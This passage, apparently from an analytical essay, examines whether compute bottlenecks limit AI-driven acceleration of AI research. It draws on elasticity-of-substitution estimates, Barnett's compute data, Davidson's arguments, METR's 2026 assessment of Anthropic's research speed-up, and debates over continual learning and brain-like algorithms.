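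$$Y = \left(0.5K^{r} + 0.5L^{r}\right)^{1/r}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

*Y* is the pace of research, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is research labour, each set to 1 at its present level. The number *s* is the elasticity of substitution. If *s* is below 1, compute and labour are complements, and the scarcer one holds research back. If *s* is above 1, they are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If *s* is 1, the formula becomes *Y* = √(*KL*).

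Suppose a developer increases its research labour tenfold and keeps the same compute. If *s* is 0.5, then *r* is −1 and the pace of research is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8 times what it was. If *s* is 2, then *r* is 0.5 and the pace is (0.5 + 0.5√10)², or 4.3 times what it was.

If a government also cuts the developer's compute to a tenth, the effect depends on *s*. With *s* at 0.5, research falls to 0.2 of its original pace, even with ten times as many people working on it. With *s* at 2, the cut removes only part of the gain from the extra people, and research still runs at 3.0 times its original pace.

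| Elasticity *s* | Pace with 10× labour | Pace with 10× labour and a tenth of the compute | Pace with the same labour and a tenth of the compute | Labour needed to make up for the cut | Fastest possible pace with today's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.18 | No amount is enough | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 81× | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 10× | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 0.43 | 2.8× | No limit |

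If the developer hires nobody, a tenfold cut in compute more than halves the pace of research in every row. The elasticity, *s*, matters most for whether the developer can regain its old pace by adding researchers. With *s* at 2, it needs fewer than three times as many. With *s* at 0.83, it needs 81 times as many, which is not feasible with human staff but may be feasible with AI systems.

The numbers are only illustrative. They give labour and compute equal weight and leave out the tendency of good ideas to become harder to find.

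### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made what they describe as the first empirical estimate of *s* for leading AI developers. They used 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

Their method relies on prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants to keep costs down will use more compute per employee. If compute can easily replace labour, the company will shift a long way. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, the ratio will barely change. In the simplest version of the model, this gives an equation that a regression can estimate:

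$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{L}\right) = s\,\ln\left(\frac{w}{p}\right) + \text{constant}$$

Here *w* is the wage and *p* is the price of compute. The estimate of *s* was 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, measured as research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of *s* became −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *s* is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

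The two versions give different results because they measure the price of compute differently. The price of a single operation fell sharply relative to wages, and companies bought far more operations per employee, which looks like substituting compute for labor. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, and compute took a growing share of their spending. On this reading, they could not do without the experiments.

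There is a statistical reason to doubt the 2.58 estimate. Adding the size of training runs to the regression changed it completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. But the data behind the −0.10 estimate are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always one-third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments, whose effect they wanted to measure, the same for every company in every year. They acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong".

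The assumption also fits poorly with Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D as on final training runs. An error of the same factor throughout the decade would not affect the regression, but a change in the ratio would, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the ratio changed.

The frontier-experiments estimate stays close to zero or below it in most alternative tests. The raw-compute estimate is less stable. It falls to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, with a different calculation of compute prices. With so few observations, neither estimate deserves much confidence, but the comparison does show that the answer depends on whether researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models.

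### How much compute past discoveries took

One way to test this is to estimate how much compute researchers used to make past discoveries. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who works at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, Barnett estimated the total number of operations used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware.

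Many of the totals are small. The transformer paper used about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, including the models trained for comparison. Nine of the 36 improvements needed negligible compute. Several of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so checking that they worked didn't require training a whole model.

Some improvements that needed few operations still needed many chips. Developing ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model's training over many processors, took a negligible number of operations but used hardware with the capacity of about 50 H100s. A limit on the number of chips might have stopped that research, even though a limit on operations would not have.

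Barnett then asked which improvements researchers could have developed under a strict compute cap. About half would have been possible with the compute used to train GPT-2, and about the same share with eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also thinks the count overstates the effect of a cap, since researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully.

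The main weakness of this evidence is that it covers only successful, published experiments. A team may have tried dozens of ideas before the one in its paper, and other teams may later have spent much more to find out whether that idea worked in large models. The paper that introduced the transformer showed that it was a good design for translation, but not that a developer should spend hundreds of millions of dollars training one. Barnett's list also leaves out post-training and anything the leading companies have kept secret.

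Counting each improvement once is also a poor guide to how much progress a cap on compute would have prevented. If the transformer supplied most of the gain in efficiency, as the MIT experiments suggest, then the most valuable improvement on the list was among those that took the least compute to discover, which supports the view that research can advance independently of compute. The Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data, by contrast, describes how models change as they grow, so researchers could hardly have established it without training large ones.

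The compute used in the experiments behind a new improvement has also been growing, by 2.53× a year (95% confidence interval 1.86× to 3.38×), excluding the nine improvements that needed almost none. If the trend continues, the median improvement in 2028 will take about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and a cap at that level might slow research. But the compute used in training runs has grown faster, by about 5× a year. Over three years, compute grows 125-fold for training runs and 16-fold for the experiments, so published discoveries have come from experiments that are small relative to frontier training runs, and getting smaller.

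### What researchers expected from unlimited colleagues

Forethought's interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine a company replacing each employee with 30 AI copies. Each copy would have the same skills as the employee and think 30 times as fast, so the company would have 900 times as much research labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have additional compute to run the copies.

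If research depended only on labour, and the extra labour were as useful as the existing labour, progress would be 900 times as fast. The interviewees, who spoke in March 2024, expected a much smaller speedup.

| Researcher | Progress that would normally take | Time with 900× labour | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 10 or 30 years | 2, 4–5 or 10 years | 1.5–3× |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3× |
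| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20× |
| 4 | 3 or 10 years | 0.3 or 3–4 years | 2.5–10× |
| 5 | 3 or 10 years | 1 or 1–2 years | 3–10× |

Most of the interviewees said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. In the production function above, *s* is about 0.5 if a 900-fold increase in labour doubles the pace of research, and about 0.93 if it makes research 20 times as fast. Even the most optimistic answer therefore implies that labour and compute are complements. The true elasticity could be somewhat higher, because research might also speed up less than labour grows because so many workers are hard to coordinate, which one interviewee also mentioned.

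These were guesses by five people the interviewers knew through their professional networks. Forethought considers their views most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. But they had run experiments at these companies, and none described research that could be done without compute.

### How far better research could stretch the same compute

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that compute is a weaker bottleneck than it looks. He considers a future in which AI systems do all the research at a developer and asks how fast they could improve AI with a fixed stock of chips.

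Davidson starts from Epoch AI's objection that labour and capital are complements in much of the economy. One estimate for American manufacturing puts the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.7. If AI research were similar, he calculates, even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could make it only about six times as fast. Other economic estimates imply limits between 2 and 100 times.

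Davidson replies that such estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while AI could change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise their work around whatever has become plentiful. These are good reasons not to rely on the manufacturing figure, but they don't show that the figure for AI research is higher.

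His more direct argument is that researchers could run smaller experiments and extrapolate from the results. Barnett's figures suggest that they already do. The objection is that some methods only work in large models, and the interviewees disagreed about how much this matters. Researcher 1 thought that using smaller experiments wherever possible would make experimental work 5% faster, while Researcher 3 thought it would make the work ten times as fast. As a compromise, one interviewee suggested looking for the smallest scale at which a given experiment is still informative.

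Researchers could also **choose their experiments better**. With enough labour, they could think longer about each design, remove subtle bugs and stop unpromising runs early. Estimates of the gain ranged from 10–15% for better design to a factor of five. One interviewee argued that competent researchers already choose well and that noise in the results limits further improvement. Sceptics add that a developer can stop wasting compute only once, after which further progress takes more experiments because the easy discoveries come first.

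Davidson's third argument is that **better algorithms free compute for research**. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, researchers can run twice as many experiments on models of that capability with the same number of chips. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm raises the effective compute of experiments and final training runs in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

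Davidson answers that if the argument about near-frontier experiments were right, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is probably his best evidence, but it isn't conclusive. The number of researchers grew over the same period, which may have hidden the effect of running fewer experiments. The compute supply at the few leading companies also matters more than the world total, and it grew very quickly.

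Davidson also argues that developers need only one way around the bottleneck. They could improve fine-tuning, for example, or write better software for models to work with. One interviewee agreed that fine-tuning is limited more by talent than by compute. It is unclear whether such methods could sustain progress for long. Generating better training data, which Davidson also suggests, uses inference compute.

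Davidson concludes that *s* is most likely between 0.83 and 1. His reasoning depends heavily on his view that a limit below tenfold is implausible and one below thirtyfold "kinda implausible", a view he formed partly by talking to AI researchers. With *s* in that range, the production function implies that 900 times as much labour would speed up research by 10 to 30 times. Only Researcher 3's estimate and the highest estimates from Researchers 4 and 5 come close to that, so the interviews suggest that compute is a somewhat tighter constraint than he thinks.

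Overall, he gives a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, software improvements alone could raise effective training compute by a factor of at least 100,000 in less than a year. But even if he is right about the elasticity, research still depends on compute. With *s* between 0.83 and 1, a tenfold cut in compute and no new researchers would reduce the pace of research by about 70%. His argument is mainly about how much additional labour could speed up research, rather than how much research would slow down if compute were taken away.

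### When the researchers also run on chips

All these estimates treat labour and compute as separate inputs, which makes sense as long as the researchers are human. When an AI system does the research, its labour comes from inference compute. Whitfill and Wu's model accounts for this by counting the AI copies that the available chips can run as additional staff.

If AI systems did all the research, a tenfold cut in all of a developer's compute would leave it with a tenth of the experiments and a tenth of the researchers. In the production function, the pace of research would fall to a tenth of its old level whatever the elasticity. With human researchers, the same cut would reduce it only to between 0.18 and 0.43 of its old level for the elasticities in the table. Better algorithms could offset some of the loss by letting each chip run more copies of the AI systems, and the developer could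 also move compute from serving customers to research.

Recent economic models have not settled how much compute would limit research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers AI replacing human researchers but leaves shortages of compute for experiments to later work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues include experiment compute as a possible bottleneck in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They list how R&D spending is split between people, data, experiments and inference among the biggest unknowns, and ask AI companies to publish those figures.

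Even that information would show only what developers choose to buy at current prices. Ho and Whitfill argue that deliberate experiments are the best way to get better evidence. For instance, a developer could give randomly chosen research teams more or less compute for several months and compare what they discover.

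## What the speed-up of 2026 shows

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer and the maker of the Claude models, let METR study its internal records, though not run an experiment of this kind. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It found that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

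The speed-up suggests that research matters more than training compute. It is much weaker evidence that research can do without compute, because the AI systems doing the research run on chips, and so do the experiments they start.

### What METR saw and measured

METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms over time, its training compute, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents, according to the list quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They also held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies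 give it access to their models.

The main public figure for the speed-up comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark scale like the one that Ho and colleagues built. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This wider range allows for errors that the confidence interval does not cover, such as a poor choice of index.

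The estimate depends partly on three unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's previous estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Mowshowitz acknowledges that, with released models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once in the spring, when Anthropic announced its much larger Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

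METR also repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out. Almost every version gave a factor of about two, according to Rodriguez's *AI is now building AI twice as fast*.

METR's best guess is that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic uses more training compute than it did a year ago, but a steady rise cannot explain why progress sped up. Rodriguez reports that a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted.

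Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. Part of the remaining reasoning is that the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. But METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. And when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it was confident that the gains it could identify came from human research. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had interviewed the people involved, and that the AI models available to them at the time had given no significant help. If METR is right, most of AI's contribution came after the acceleration began.

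Anthropic's staff report a far larger effect. In informal polls, users of the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double what staff had reported for an earlier model a few months before. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because one person's productivity can rise more than the whole company's. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses an earlier, smaller figure. On one straightforward reading, a fourfold gain means that AI is worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post calls that very unlikely.

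### What compute's share might be now

Suppose growth in training compute supplied half of Anthropic's progress before October 2025 and still adds the same amount each year. If total progress has doubled, it now supplies a quarter. METR's guess of 80% lets us divide up the rest. In the table, 1 equals a year of progress at the old rate.

| Source of progress | Before | Now | Share now |
|---|---|---|---|
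| Growth in training compute | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| AI's help with research | 0 | 0.8 | 40% |
| Everything else, including human research and data | 0.5 | 0.7 | 35% |
| Total | 1.0 | 2.0 | 100% |

These numbers are illustrative. They assume, for example, that AI gave no useful help before October 2025. But the conclusion about training compute doesn't depend on the exact speed-up. Training compute's share falls from 50% to 38% if progress is 1.3 times as fast, and to 17% if it is 3 times as fast. Even if its share began at 59%, as the older estimate for language models implies, a speed-up of 1.3 would reduce it to 45%. So if training compute has kept adding the same amount, METR's result supports the contribution part of the claim, at least for one company over one year.

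The second row is harder to interpret because the gain from AI's help with research belongs to both algorithms and compute, as with the transformer. A supporter of the claim would count that help as research and credit it to algorithms, leaving compute with 25%. An opponent could credit it to compute, since it comes from models running on chips, and compute's share would then be 65%.

A further calculation gives some reason to doubt that better algorithms explain the whole acceleration. Suppose algorithms had been improving by 6× a year, the estimate by Ho and colleagues, while training compute grew 5× a year. Effective compute then grew 30× a year. For it to grow 1.9 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, with no change in the growth of training compute, algorithms would now have to improve each year by a factor of:

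$$\frac{30^{1.9}}{5} \approx 130$$

That is more than twice the highest estimate for the years up to 2025, 60×. A speed-up of 1.4 would require only about 23×. Research at Anthropic may have become extraordinarily productive, or its models' scores may have risen partly for reasons that have little to do with general efficiency, such as post-training aimed at the kinds of task in benchmarks.

### Why this is not research without compute

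METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the speed-up. The Indian Express shortened this to "More compute is not the driver", which is broader than METR's finding. Anthropic may still have greatly increased the compute it uses for experiments and for running its own models as research assistants. METR saw data on how spending on AI agents had changed over time, but Anthropic redacted the detailed description of that data.

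An Anthropic researcher quoted by Rodriguez credited some very promising directions to the fact that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Trying ten ideas this way takes a person very little effort, but each idea takes inference compute to write up as code and more compute to test. A researcher who once had to choose the best two ideas can now try all ten. This speeds up research by using more compute per researcher, so it does not show that research needs less compute.

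Anthropic's contracts suggest that it expects to need much more compute. It spent about $1.5 billion a month on compute in the first half of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that its agreements with SpaceXAI, another AI developer, will alone cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Much of this capacity will serve customers, so the sums don't show how much compute research requires.

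METR saw no evidence that a limit on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further gains in the next 12 months. That forecast is for a company with contracts for a huge amount of new capacity, and it does not carry over to a company under a compute cap. METR also isn't confident in the forecast, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

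The acceleration also does not show that labour can replace compute. A doubling is possible even if the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, so compute may still be a constraint. To separate the effects of labour and compute, one would need to know how much experiment compute Anthropic added over the same year.

METR had expected compute to hold progress back. It reasoned that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because returns to research diminish and progress depends on scaling up compute, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast (*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary on uncutnews.ch). AI labour could be that input. If so, the result is evidence against the view that progress can only go as fast as training compute grows, though most critics of the claim don't need to hold a view that strong.

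This evidence does little to support the depth part of the claim. METR heard that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with only some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR's conclusion as being that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Trying ten ideas to see which works is closer to the accumulated refinements described earlier than to long-run conceptual research. If Anthropic can double its pace that way, refinement is more powerful than supporters of the depth part tend to assume, though it may still fall short of AGI.

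### How far to trust the doubling

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its general conclusions, but it admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. NDTV also reports some disagreement within METR's team.

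The strongest objection Rodriguez has seen comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord concludes from the same scores that progress was only 1.4 times as fast. His conclusion and METR's finding on training compute can both be right if Anthropic's training compute grew at its usual average rate but much of the growth came in a single step.

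Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That is a good reason for METR to hold its view, but a weaker one for readers who can't see the evidence. The public scores alone give no strong grounds for preferring 1.9 to 1.4.

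Mythos also shows how hard it is to separate research from scale. Mowshowitz wrote in April that the jump came from Anthropic working out how to train a model of that size usefully. If so, a human discovery produced much of the gain, but it was another scale-dependent improvement, because it only helped if Anthropic had the compute to build the larger model.

The earlier period may also be a poor baseline. METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies'. Ramez Naam, a writer sceptical of forecasts of very rapid progress, calculated in April that Mythos broke the trend for Claude models but not for the industry, because Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead of them.

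If Anthropic was catching up, its pace is weak evidence about progress at the frontier. METR offers another explanation, that Anthropic may have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals did. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

The 2024 speed-up that Ho and colleagues found happened without AI systems working as researchers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that it seems to coincide with the release of reasoning models, so a new training method may have been enough to change the pace across the industry. A similar change in method may have contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, which METR thinks had important causes other than help from AI.

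Finally, the index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress on other work may have sped up less. Results on tests can differ widely from results in practice. METR's *Notes* record a March 2026 finding that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the code changes that recent AI agents had written and that had passed a standard programming benchmark.

The speed-up may also be understated. Some growth rates have risen further in recent months, more automation could speed research up again, and the index has sometimes understated real-world effects. Rodriguez gives METR's example of mathematics, where test scores have not improved much faster even as AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Anthropic's progress has probably accelerated, but by how much is less certain than "twice as fast" implies. The 80% attributed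 to AI is even less certain, because outsiders can check so little of it.

### Earlier reports from Anthropic and OpenAI

In the year before METR's assessment, Anthropic repeatedly reported on its own pace. In May 2026 METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

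Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In July Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code still implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what individual researchers could do. His estimate is for individuals and, as with the staff polls, the company's overall progress need not have sped up as much.

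In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had accelerated its research progress by "less than a factor of 2", below the threshold the company had set for itself, which was fitting two years of progress into one. Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 when it ran Anthropic's private numbers. By Anthropic's own measurement, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish by August, under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

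McCandlish responded to METR's assessment by promising a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic also said in its latest filing for its stock-market listing that it has now crossed its threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expects from its next models. It was still evaluating what that implied. Anthropic had some reason to advertise rapid progress while preparing to sell shares, but it also had a reason to stay below the threshold, because it had tied stricter security and monitoring to crossing it.

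*Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, two months before METR's findings, reports that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated research intern. This is a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. But Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning. OpenAI's figures on what AI can do fit METR's picture of AI as an assistant, but they don't measure how much faster OpenAI's models are improving as a result.

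The theory of how AI research might speed itself up also predates the assessment. METR's note on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues is dated 22 July 2026. Cunningham and colleagues model whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain the acceleration. A better AI model speeds up research, which produces the next model sooner, but each further improvement may also be harder to find. If the first effect is stronger, progress keeps accelerating, and if the second is stronger, the speed-up fades. METR's doubling is compatible with both outcomes, since one year of faster progress doesn't show whether the following year will be faster again. The doubling also doesn't show how much experiment compute each round of improvement would need.

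Naam objects that real research work has changed much less than the benchmarks suggest. He had already argued in September that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds OpenAI data running to October. He measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes with 80% reliability. Between June and October, this length grew far more slowly on OpenAI's internal work than popular forecasts or extrapolations from METR's benchmark results had predicted. He blames the benchmarks, which need tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong and so leave out most of the mess of real work.

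A forum post from the spring, *Over eight months of progress in two*, is an example of the extrapolation he criticises. It used Mythos's jump in benchmark scores to predict that the model could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person 87 hours. The figure for Anthropic's previous leading model was about 12 hours.

Naam's evidence counts more against forecasts that AI will soon do long research projects alone than against METR's finding. An assistant that can't reliably finish a week's work may still test several ideas in an afternoon, and METR attributes most of AI's contribution to that kind of help. Naam also uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the doubling. Anthropic has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't tell whether the gap he finds at OpenAI also exists there.

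## Whether AGI still needs ideas that nobody has had

Anthropic may have doubled its pace largely by having AI help with refinements. The depth part of the claim is that refinement alone will not reach AGI, because present methods lack something that only new ideas can supply. Even if that is right, compute may still matter, because finding the missing idea might take experiments that fill a data centre, though one researcher with a single chip might find it.

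### What the sceptics think is missing

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024 and now runs the research company Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2025, Sutskever divided recent AI history into two periods. From about 2012 to 2020, researchers tried many things to see what worked. From 2020 to 2025, they mostly applied more data and compute to a recipe they already trusted. Companies liked this because it was a much safer investment than asking researchers for new ideas. But the supply of data is finite, and Sutskever doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He expects a return to the age of research, "just with big computers". He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing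 (The Decoder, 2025).

Sutskever thinks the most fundamental gap is that models generalise far worse than people do. He compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He thinks a student who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well will probably have the better career. He accepts that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so quickly, but mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better way of learning, which a machine could have too. He has ideas about how it works but declined to describe them in public, so outsiders cannot judge them.

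Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long argued that text alone teaches a model too little about how the physical world behaves. He wants AI to learn from video and other sensory data by predicting, in abstract terms rather than pixel by pixel, what will happen, and to plan with those predictions. In September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy reported, in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, that he considers large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Sutskever credits him with the point that people learn to drive after ten hours of practice. But Sutskever thinks evolution may partly explain this, since at five he could already recognise cars well enough for driving.

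Richard Sutton's main complaint is that language models stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he calls them both a good and a bad example of "The Bitter Lesson", his essay favoring methods that make heavy use of compute. They scaled by absorbing the internet, but the internet is a finite stock of human knowledge, and he expects relying on it to hold them back. He also considers synthetic data a mistake. Khurram Javed, his former student and the co-founder of their company, Oak Lab, gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. To generate the right training data, somebody would first have to work out how such a drone should fly, which would be unnecessary if the drone learned from its own flights.

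A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, which developers usually freeze before release. Continual learning would mean updating them as the model works. Javed explains that if a developer updates a whole model on one new example, the model loses much of what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, avoids this by updating its autocomplete model on large batches of data from many users, which a model learning from one person's work would not have.

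Sutton's remedy has two parts. Each weight would have its own learning rate, which the system would also learn, so that most weights hardly change when a new example arrives. The network would also keep adding units with random weights, because ordinary training gradually uses up the random variety a network starts with, which makes further learning harder. Further training would test whether the added units were useful. Sutton and his colleagues have published an algorithm for this second part in *Nature*, but combining the two parts at large scale is still a plan. According to Patel's summary in *Richard Sutton* (2025), if Sutton is right, no amount of scaling would let today's models learn on the job, and an architecture that could do so would make them obsolete.

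### The case for a simple undiscovered algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that a system built on it would need very little compute.

Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. He describes the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units, and argues that the whole design must be fairly simple because it has to fit in the genome. With no change to that design, people invented farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works. If any of them were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a program with human abilities. He concludes that a very different learning algorithm exists and that nobody has found it yet.

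He guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would take something like one consumer gaming chip. He also thinks that once the method does anything that resembles AGI, 0–30 person-years of research would take it to superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, estimates that the same step would take millions of person-years.

The difference comes from how the two kinds of system learn. A language model gains useful abilities early by imitating human text, but it is unclear how to get the model much beyond what people already know. Byrnes compares a brain-like system to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and getting it far beyond that level took very little more. He expects that any obstacle that could stop a brain-like system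 short of superintelligence would have stopped it much earlier.

His figure of 0–30 person-years leaves out the work needed to reach that point, which he says is most of the work. People have already spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex. In his view, the discovery takes little compute but may take a great deal of research.

Commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* questioned several steps in its argument. One suggested that a human brain performs roughly 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in a lifetime. A gaming chip running at 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second would need about 95 years to do that many, so training on one chip is practical only if the brain's algorithm needs far fewer operations. But the commenter estimated that this much compute would cost only about $200,000, falling to $30,000 in five years. Even at $200,000, many small companies could afford the run.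 The commenter saw this as a reason to expect AGI sooner, since researchers can now afford many experiments of that size. If so, cheap compute helps make the discovery likely.

Another commenter pointed out that several rival designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, and inferred that most gains come from scale. Someone replied that the designs might all share the same limitation. A third argued that if language models stall, there is no good reason to expect a better method within ten years, because neuroscientists have long been looking for the brain's algorithm. The brain shows that a better way of learning is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that the method is simple or would run efficiently on chips.

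### Whether notes can replace learning

*Teaching AI to learn* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes three of the ways developers already work around frozen weights. They can add a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model, let the model look things up in a database, or give it a context window (its working text) of a million tokens or more. The article compares the added weights to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but would be an impractical way to turn it into a motorcycle repair manual.

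Some researchers think such methods are enough. Nathan Lambert, quoted in the same article, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* that continual learning can be a property of a whole system, even if the language model inside it never changes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, though its proposal for training models to use their memories well is an untested sketch. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues instead that methods that do update the weights may be closer than most people assume.

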